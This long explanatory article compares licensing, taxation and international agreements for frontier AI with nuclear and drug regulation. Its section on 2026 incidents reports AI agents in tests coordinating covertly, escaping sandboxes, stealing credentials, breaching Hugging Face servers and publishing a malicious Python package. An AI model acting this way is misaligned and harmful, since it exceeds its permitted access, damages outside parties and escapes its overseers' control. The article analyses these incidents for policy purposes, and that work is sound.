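# Licences, taxes and international agreements as ways to govern frontier AI development

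## What licences, taxes and treaties could do about frontier AI

Governments have three main ways to restrain the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI): licences, taxes and international agreements. Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful without permission from an authority, which can refuse or withdraw that permission. A tax leaves the activity lawful but makes it more expensive. An international agreement commits several states to the same limits, so that a company cannot escape them by moving between those states and no state has to restrict development alone. Governments have long used such instruments on nuclear power, medicines and banks, but most versions for AI are still proposals.

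### Frontier models and the computing behind them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model stops being one when better models appear, even if it hasn't changed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The difference matters to a regulator because a dangerous model is still dangerous after better ones appear, and by then many more people can build one like it.

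Few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI have the most computing power of any developers (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because the company that trains a model often doesn't own the building and the chips, lawmakers have to specify which of these companies a rule applies to.

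The usual point of control is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for choosing it. First, frontier training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Second, a supplier can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Third, compute is easy to count. Fourth, the chip supply chain depends on very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the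 finest circuits.

Lawmakers set a threshold of compute, revenue or capability above which a rule applies. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it spent more computing time on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the smaller o1-mini to show the threshold's weakness, because it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. None of the current thresholds counts the compute used to run a model.

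A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators also have to rely on developers' own figures because no regime has an independent technical way to check them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on a company's annual spending on research or computing, but they concede that nobody has found a better proxy than training compute among the properties of models themselves.

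### The harms, and the incidents of 2026

Licences, taxes and treaties are meant to reduce several kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do damage. Another is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it and they fail to stop it in time. A third is economic disruption, above all job losses. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report 2026 groups risks in a similar way, into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the report. The sustainable-development institute IISD notes that the report's systemic risks include effects on the labour market.

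Misuse is already routine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The evidence on control, by contrast, changed in the summer of 2026.

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Copies of one model, running as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), began leaving notes for one another on an internal server for software packages and reached the internet through that server. In July OpenAI tested the model, with reduced safeguards, on hacking exercises. Agents that could not solve an exercise searched for the answers elsewhere. They gathered login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed. They used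 these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. The agents shared the credentials with one another on 10 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records and publish *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside contractor's test environment was supposed to be sealed but had an open connection to the internet. In one run, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install their software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Through one of them, the model obtained a security company's credentials and got into the company's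 infrastructure. A fourth incident came to light in August. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins during tests, and that Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a public portal for health statistics in June. By late September, the companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

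People disagree about how much these cases prove about loss of control. Ortutay reports that critics of the industry blame many of them on lax security at the companies. Anthropic at first called its own incidents closer to operational failures, but withdrew that judgement in September after re-running parts of the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real did little to change its behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. The company now describes the conduct as misaligned and reckless, while stressing that the models kept to their assigned exercises and hid nothing. Both explanations have some merit, and they call for different remedies. An inspector could find bad isolation in a facility, but recklessness is a fault in the product itself, and Anthropic's own audits before release had given no warning of it.

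On either reading of the OpenAI case, the main model was never for sale, so a rule that applied only at public release would have missed it. Such a rule would also miss internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside its own company before or without public release.

### Why a developer's own caution may fall short

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it. Suppose a company can save $1 million by isolating a test less thoroughly, but doing so adds a 1% chance of $500 million in damage to other firms. The expected damage is $5 million, but if the company would pay for none of it, it still profits from the weaker isolation. A $5 million charge would remove that incentive. A tax like this, equal to the harm an activity does to others, is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Setting one requires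 knowing the probability and size of the damage, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence for frontier AI.

The 2026 incidents fit the pattern in part. Hugging Face and the companies in Anthropic's tests had no say in how those tests ran. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion, so they could hardly have sued over it. Inside OpenAI, a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with the server's failure in July did not understand what that meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own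 safety commitments in the past two years.

Developers suffer some of the harm themselves, through damage to their reputation and their own systems and the loss of customers, and they have acted on it. In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of another. But a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue, which may be why Anthropic says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable" approach to the pace of development.

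Externalities can also be positive. If a model speeds up medical research, patients who never paid the developer benefit, and a rule that delays the model harms them. Job losses also fall on outsiders, but economists usually treat losses caused by a cheaper competitor separately from other externalities, because buyers gain what the displaced worker loses. The argument for taxing AI because of job losses is mostly about sharing the gains.

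### What each instrument acts on

A licence can attach to four different things, and the choice decides what the authority examines.

| The licence attaches to | The authority examines | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Management, finances, safety procedures | A bank |
| A site | The security and operation of one facility | A nuclear power station |
| A single model | Test results and safeguards for one product | A medicine |
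| A person | Training, competence and conduct | A doctor |

A government can require separate licences at different stages of AI development. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) sketched a system in which Microsoft would need one licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. The regulator could refuse a licence at each stage, but each stage would also add cost and delay. Smith warned that overly complex rules could needlessly halt progress or entrench a handful of large companies, which can afford the lawyers.

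Under prior approval, nobody may use or sell a particular model until an authority has judged it acceptable. This is much stricter than a duty to disclose, under which a developer must publish its safety plans or report its accidents but needs nobody's consent to go ahead. Under liability, the developer proceeds at its own risk and pays if a court finds it responsible for harm. Liability suits harm that victims can detect, trace and measure, and that the developer can afford to compensate. Supporters of licensing doubt that the worst AI accidents would meet those conditions. Opponents answer that an authority deciding in advance will often have to guess. Smith, who favours licensing, describes the science of testing models as "very much in its infancy".

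Taxes on AI differ in what they tax. A compute tax applies to inputs, whether AI chips, data centres or hours of computing, so it raises the cost of training even if the model never earns anything. A token tax applies to output, counted in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. If the government collects it only on sales, training and internal deployment go untaxed. A profits tax applies only to companies that make money, and its main use is to raise revenue. It does little to change what companies build, since the most profitable plan before tax is generally still the most profitable after it. All of these taxes set a price and let companies decide how much computing to buy, whereas a cap sets the amount. They are all vulnerable to leakage, the movement of an activity to a place where the rule does not apply. Developers that rent their computing, for example, could shift some of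 it abroad by changing supplier.

Agreements between states are partly an answer to leakage. They may be legally binding or only declare an intention, and some provide for verification, which lets the parties check each other's compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspectors. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023, is neither binding nor verified. Koopmanschap and Barten break an agreement down into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of checking compliance. In their analysis, the hardest technical task is finding computing that a state has hidden. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms make dangerous capabilities possible in such small facilities, the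 search for hidden computing will be the first part of verification to fail.

### The licensing debate of 2023

The debate over AI licences took shape in 2023, in three episodes. None produced a law, and all concerned models much weaker than those of 2026.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which opposed the idea. The law firm Pillsbury reported that Altman and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also backed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

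Anderljung and colleagues published their paper that July. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough, and proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to the government, and enforcement, with licensing as one option. They were more cautious about licensing than Altman had been. They thought it made sense only for the highest-risk activities and might be an excessive burden if applied to the models of the day. They also warned that a licence to release a model might come too late, because thieves could steal the model before its release and developers often use models internally or in small trials first. The OpenAI incident three years later supports their concern about the period before release, though that harm came from the model's own actions during a test.

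On 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for an AI law. The text from Blumenthal's office proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and accident reporting. The senators also wanted victims to be able to sue, and they wanted export controls, which keep certain goods, software or technology from going to foreign persons or countries without an export licence.

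The legal blog Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of that year. Congress has not passed such a licensing law, though bills introduced in 2026 revive parts of the idea. Altman's public position had shifted by May 2025, when he asked in Senate testimony for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this testimony with his appearance two years earlier.

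## Nuclear energy: site licences and international inspection

Each country licenses its own nuclear reactors, mainly to prevent accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Proposals for governing AI have borrowed from both systems.

### How a US reactor gets its licence

In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the original procedure, under which a company needs a permit to build and then a licence to operate. The company first submits a safety analysis covering the design, the site and possible accidents, and an assessment of the environmental effects. NRC staff check the design against the regulations and consider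 factors such as earthquakes, the surrounding population and emergency plans. An independent committee also advises the commissioners on safety. The law requires a public hearing, held by a board of one lawyer and two technical specialists, before the NRC can issue the construction permit. Once the design is final, the company submits a second safety analysis with its operating procedures, and the staff and the committee review the plant again.

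Since 1989 a company has instead been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The licence lists the tests that the finished plant must pass, and the NRC must confirm the results before the plant may run. A company can also get approval for a site before it picks a reactor, or for a standard design before it picks a site. The people who operate the reactor's controls also need personal licences.

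A combined licence works because engineers can predict how a plant will behave, so the regulator can write the final tests before construction starts. AI developers can't yet make such predictions about their models. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release. A licence for a training run would therefore have to rest mostly on the security of the site and the developer's procedures. The regulator would make a second decision once the model exists, which is closer to the older two-step procedure.

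The industry pays for most of this work. The NRC has a budget of $971.5 million for 2026 and must recover about $818.8 million of it from licensees and applicants, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). About $188 million comes from charges for specific services, such as reviewing an application, at $337 per hour of staff time. Annual fees supply the rest. The annual fee for an operating power reactor is $5,554,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. The NRC has also capped what it charges for a review and introduced a reduced rate of $154 per hour for developers of advanced reactors.

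If eight AI developers shared a bill of the same size, each would pay about $100 million a year. That is affordable compared with the cost of a frontier system, but an agency funded by only eight companies might find it harder to resist pressure from any one of them.

### Capped and pooled accident insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay for an accident and spreads the cost among its members. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which makes roughly $15 billion available. A surcharge of up to 5% brings the total to more than $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress decides whether to provide more.

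Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors split the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. The charge is the same for every power reactor of 100 megawatts or more (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so owners pay the same however carefully they run their reactors.

The cap was meant to attract private investment, and the NRC says it helped. The scheme falls short of a Pigouvian tax because the charge does not vary with the risk and owners do not bear any damage above the cap. The pool does give every owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, but it has had little practical test. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer of cover at the time.

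A pool of AI developers would be much smaller than the nuclear industry's. Eight companies paying $158 million each would raise less than $1.3 billion, so each would have to contribute far more to cover a catastrophe. Insurers would also need to establish which model caused the harm, whereas a reactor accident has a known location and owner.

### What licensing did to safety and construction

US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The agency may demand more if the benefits exceed the costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Three Mile Island had a licence when its accident happened, but it is hard to say how many accidents this regime has prevented, since nobody can observe the same reactors without a regulator.

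There is better evidence that licensing lets a regulator impose improvements on plants already in operation. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which led to the evacuation of an estimated 160,000 people, the NRC ordered US reactor operators to prepare for floods and earthquakes more severe than their plants were designed to withstand. In 2019, however, the commissioners removed a staff-drafted requirement that the emergency equipment withstand newly evaluated flood and earthquake hazards, because the majority thought it failed the cost-benefit test. Critics of nuclear power say the NRC is too reluctant to impose costly rules, while the industry often says that such rules add little to already large safety margins.

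By late 2008, companies had announced up to 30 new US reactors. They completed two in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024, and abandoned two in South Carolina in 2017 after construction had begun. The NRC's *New Reactors*, a page archived in January 2017, lists six projects that held combined licences. Four of them never reached construction, even though their owners had permission to build. The Congressional Research Service attributes the retreat mainly to falling natural gas prices and uncertainty about limits on carbon dioxide. Economics also explains most closures of existing reactors. Of the 13 that shut between 2013 and 2022, seven could not compete in their electricity markets and three needed expensive repairs.

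Licensing may still be partly to blame. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which supports nuclear power, cites NRC estimates of three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven for the two-step route, and argues that long reviews deter investors. Its later report, *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024), concludes that the NRC could not handle many applications without major changes. Safety rules can also make a plant more expensive to build after it is licensed. *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, puts spending on the South Carolina reactors at nearly $10 billion and says the Georgia project's original $14 billion estimate more than doubled. None of these figures separates the cost of regulation from the cost of poor management.

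In March 2026 the NRC proposed shorter hearings so that it could finish licensing within 18 months. At a congressional hearing that January, critics had attacked the Trump administration for dismissing a commissioner without cause and for requiring the White House budget office to approve NRC rules. They argued that Congress had created a separate NRC to keep the department promoting nuclear power from influencing safety decisions. Supporters said the administration was removing unnecessary obstacles.

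A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, so a slow review takes up only a small part of the reactor's life. Belfield expects a new generation of frontier AI models every one to two years, so a model could be obsolete before even an 18-month review ended.

### The treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, rests on a bargain. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection, and in return they could obtain civilian nuclear technology. Members may not export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without such weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. US law also requires a country to conclude a cooperation agreement with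 Washington before it receives American nuclear technology.

IAEA safeguards resemble a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, including new ones as soon as it decides to build them. Plant operators keep accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own counts and measurements. They can count fuel assemblies, but they have to measure gas or powder. Some of that material always stays behind in pipes and equipment, so a small discrepancy does not prove theft. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it.

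The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes how a state might cheat. It could falsify its records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another plant for the length of an inspection, or remove material a little at a time. The agency plans its inspections using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components |
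|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built its conversion plants and tested everything else the bomb needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the principle that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the time it takes to convert the material. In practice, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). A well-prepared state that started with metal could finish the components in less than a month.

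Auditing declared material also reveals little about a secret plant. Inspectors missed Iraq's weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991. In response, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. In these states, the agency can try to reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union notes that the agency has reached this conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others.

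### South Africa, North Korea and Iran

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations. Its greatest success was probably in South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. After the government disclosed the programme in 1993, inspectors examined the old production records and sites and found no sign that the government had hidden anything. But South Africa wanted to be believed and gave the inspectors unusually free access.

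In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows members to withdraw on three months' notice. A 1994 deal with the United States only delayed its withdrawal. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspection had exposed the violation, but other governments failed to reverse it. In a 2025 speech that Energy Jobline (2025) reposted, the IAEA's director general said North Korea was continuing its weapons programme in defiance of the UN Security Council.

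In Iran, war interrupted the inspections. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the bombing. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. By November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* quotes the agency on its "loss of continuity of knowledge", which means that after a long gap inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier count of nuclear material.

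Iran and Western governments dispute who is to blame for the halt in inspections at Iran's bombed nuclear sites. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), Murphy reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV. Whoever is to blame, the inspectors depend on states to let them in.

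### An IAEA for AI and a Secure Chips Agreement

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, the Pope and several companies and academics called for an IAEA for AI, but nobody had worked out a substantial plan. Belfield's paper proposes one that starts with national rules. A company would notify its government before a frontier training run, and later would have to submit a structured argument that the run was safe, much as nuclear operators do for their plants. Eventually it might need prior approval. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

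An International AI Agency would then set common standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would be the counterpart to the NPT, making access to the best chips depend on compliance with the agency's standards. Belfield divides both into phases.

| Phase | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government institutes test the newest frontier models | Suppliers record each advanced chip in a registry |
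| 2 | The institutes share data and test models together | Each holder answers for its chips; auditors make random checks |
| 3 | Governments agree common safeguards at AI summits | Makers build security features into the chips |
| 4 | The agency monitors compliance, partly by remote means | Members withhold advanced chips from states outside the agency's regime |
| 5 | Auditors try out inspections of data centres | |

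Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. In the third phase, chips might need to pass a location check. A computer at a known place would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply, and a late reply would suggest that someone had moved the chip farther away. Other features could stop users from linking many chips into a training cluster, or make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed certificate.

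The fourth phase would put pressure on states because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects the first members to be the United States and its allies, without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to US export controls and Western fears of espionage. That would make the scheme easier to start but leave a major AI power uninspected. He also mentions a different design, by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body would certify whole jurisdictions, as happens in civil aviation, rather than monitor individual companies and data centres.

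### How far the comparison holds

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical and scarce, and their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. Controls could also be narrow, since he and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up about 0.00026% of all chips. But a bomb-maker must physically possess the uranium, whereas a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet. A registry of chip locations alone would miss this, so Belfield also wants cloud companies to report large computing jobs.

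A compute threshold is also less stable than the 8 kg threshold for plutonium. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, but better algorithms keep reducing the training compute needed for a given capability, so no amount of compute can serve as a permanent threshold.

The biggest difference from nuclear material is that a trained model can be copied. The owner of 25 kg of uranium can notice when it is stolen, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, leaves the original in place and can make any number of further copies. Belfield concedes that a trained model is intangible, but replies that training is a physical process that inspectors can watch much as they watch enrichment. This is a good answer for models that have not yet been trained, but a weak one for stolen models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. His plan therefore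 depends on developers' security, and he wrote in 2024 that no developer met the level of security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders.

Private ownership need not prevent inspections, since the NRC inspects the many US reactors that companies own. Trade secrets are a harder problem. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose trade secrets. Belfield suggests limiting visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors would check randomly chosen racks for tampering and would not look at the models. He also points to the rigorous inspections that another international body carries out under the ban on chemical weapons.

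A country can generate nuclear power with low-enriched uranium and never make weapons material, so under the NPT it can give up the bomb and keep the electricity. This bargain is weaker for AI because civilian uses can't be separated as cleanly from harmful ones. A model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Belfield's proposed agency would therefore promote safe development of frontier AI rather than ban it, and members would get chips and a share of the benefits. This copies the IAEA's dual role of promoting and policing nuclear energy, even though the United States separated those two jobs at home. Belfield also accepts that countries without access may resent the arrangement, as many resent the NPT, and that controls encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival chip industries.

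Violations would be harder to recognise in AI than in nuclear energy. Nuclear work can leave traces in dust that inspectors collect, and missing material is suspicious whatever its owner meant to do with it. A frontier data centre is easy to see. Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, some 500 times what Koopmanschap and Barten estimate satellites can reliably spot. But a lawful run and a forbidden one may look the same from outside. Remote checks could show that a chip was busy without showing what it was computing, so inspectors would need other evidence. They might also arrive too late. The Hugging Face incident unfolded within days, and an inspector working to the IAEA's one-month goal for uranium could have missed the chance to prevent the damage.

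Critics of an IAEA for AI add that governments broadly agreed on the nuclear danger when the agency began in 1957, but have no such agreement about AI. They also call the IAEA a failure. Belfield replies that the leading states already treat frontier AI as a national security issue and that tests of new models will show how serious the danger is. He also says that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. The agency's record supports this favourable view more for routine inspection than for enforcement.

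The IAEA did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, and Belfield thinks the AI institutions he proposes could also take years or decades to build. He assumes that frontier training will require ever larger concentrations of chips throughout that period, and he accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made such concentrations unnecessary.

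## Medicines: approval before sale

A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The approval covers a single product and the uses stated on its label, whereas a reactor licence covers a site. This system is the best-known example of prior approval, and people who want governments to judge AI models before release often cite it.

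### From first human test to pharmacy

After testing a drug on animals, the company must apply to the FDA for permission to test it on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, the application must include the animal results, manufacturing information, the trial plans and details of the researchers. A team that includes a doctor, a statistician and a chemist has 30 days to review it. The team can delay or stop the trial with a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, but holds are rare. Trials usually go through three phases.

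| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find tolerable doses and early side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about safety and plan phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | Show whether the drug works and find rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

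Multiplying these rates shows that only 6–7% of drugs get through all three phases. The failure rates in CenterWatch's *Major problems leading to phase 3 failures* imply about 17%, though they count trials rather than drugs. Ken Getz of Tufts University told CenterWatch that most drugs spend five to seven years in trials and that direct trial costs for the typical drug are several hundred million dollars.

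To win approval, the company needs "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect the company claims. Patients may recover by themselves, or feel better because they expect to, so researchers compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. They usually assign patients to the groups at random and try to keep them from knowing which treatment they get. The outcome they measure is called the endpoint. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, distinguishes a clinical endpoint, such as survival, from a surrogate endpoint, which only predicts a benefit to the patient. Tumour shrinkage is a common surrogate.

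The FDA traditionally asked for two successful trials. In February 2026, two of its senior officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. They acknowledged that if companies tested 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would pass one trial by luck and only 6 would pass two. But they argued that knowledge of how a drug works in the body now provides much of the assurance that a second trial once did. They estimated that one such trial costs $30–150 million. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

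After the trials, the company submits all its data. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and aims to approve or reject most standard applications in about ten months. Reviewers ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks when doctors and patients follow the label. The FDA can therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

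After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects, inspects factories and may require further studies. It can add warnings to the label or take the drug off the market. This later stage is less reliable than the review before sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

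### Fees that pay for reviewers

Congress introduced fees for drug companies in 1992 and has to renew them every five years. The current law runs until September 2027. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists fees for the 2027 fiscal year of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product. Small companies can ask the FDA to waive the fee for their first application. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports base revenue of about $1.5 billion. Annual fees supply 80% of the revenue and application fees the other 20%, according to an FDA notice.

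In return for the fees, the agency commits to time limits for its reviews. It says the fees have played an important role in speeding up approval. Because the fees come with time limits, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from extra staff and how much from the deadlines.

A regulator that depends on companies' fees might become too lenient towards them. Two features of the fee system reduce this risk. A company pays the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. The agency also sets its rates each year to reach a revenue target, so approving more drugs mainly lowers the fee for each one. The system's renewal every five years is a weakness because it gives companies a regular chance to press for easier terms.

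*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes funding an AI regulator through fees like the FDA's. Judging by its base revenue, the FDA collects its annual fee on roughly 3,000 products, whereas an AI regulator would have only a handful of large developers to charge.

### Is the FDA too strict or too lax?

A regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful (a Type I error) or reject one that works (a Type II error). Critics suspect the FDA of worrying too much about bad drugs, because people injured by one can complain to newspapers and to Congress, while people who die for lack of a good drug rarely know that it could have existed.

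Their classic evidence concerns a 1962 law. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it, and Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. According to the economist Sam Peltzman's figures, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He compared the net effect to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. In a summary of his findings, Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) adds that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug but did not make ineffective drugs less common.

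Critics of the FDA still make this argument. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the 1962 law a second and worse thalidomide tragedy. They point out that requiring proof of effectiveness would have done little to prevent the first one, because the problem was the drug's safety.

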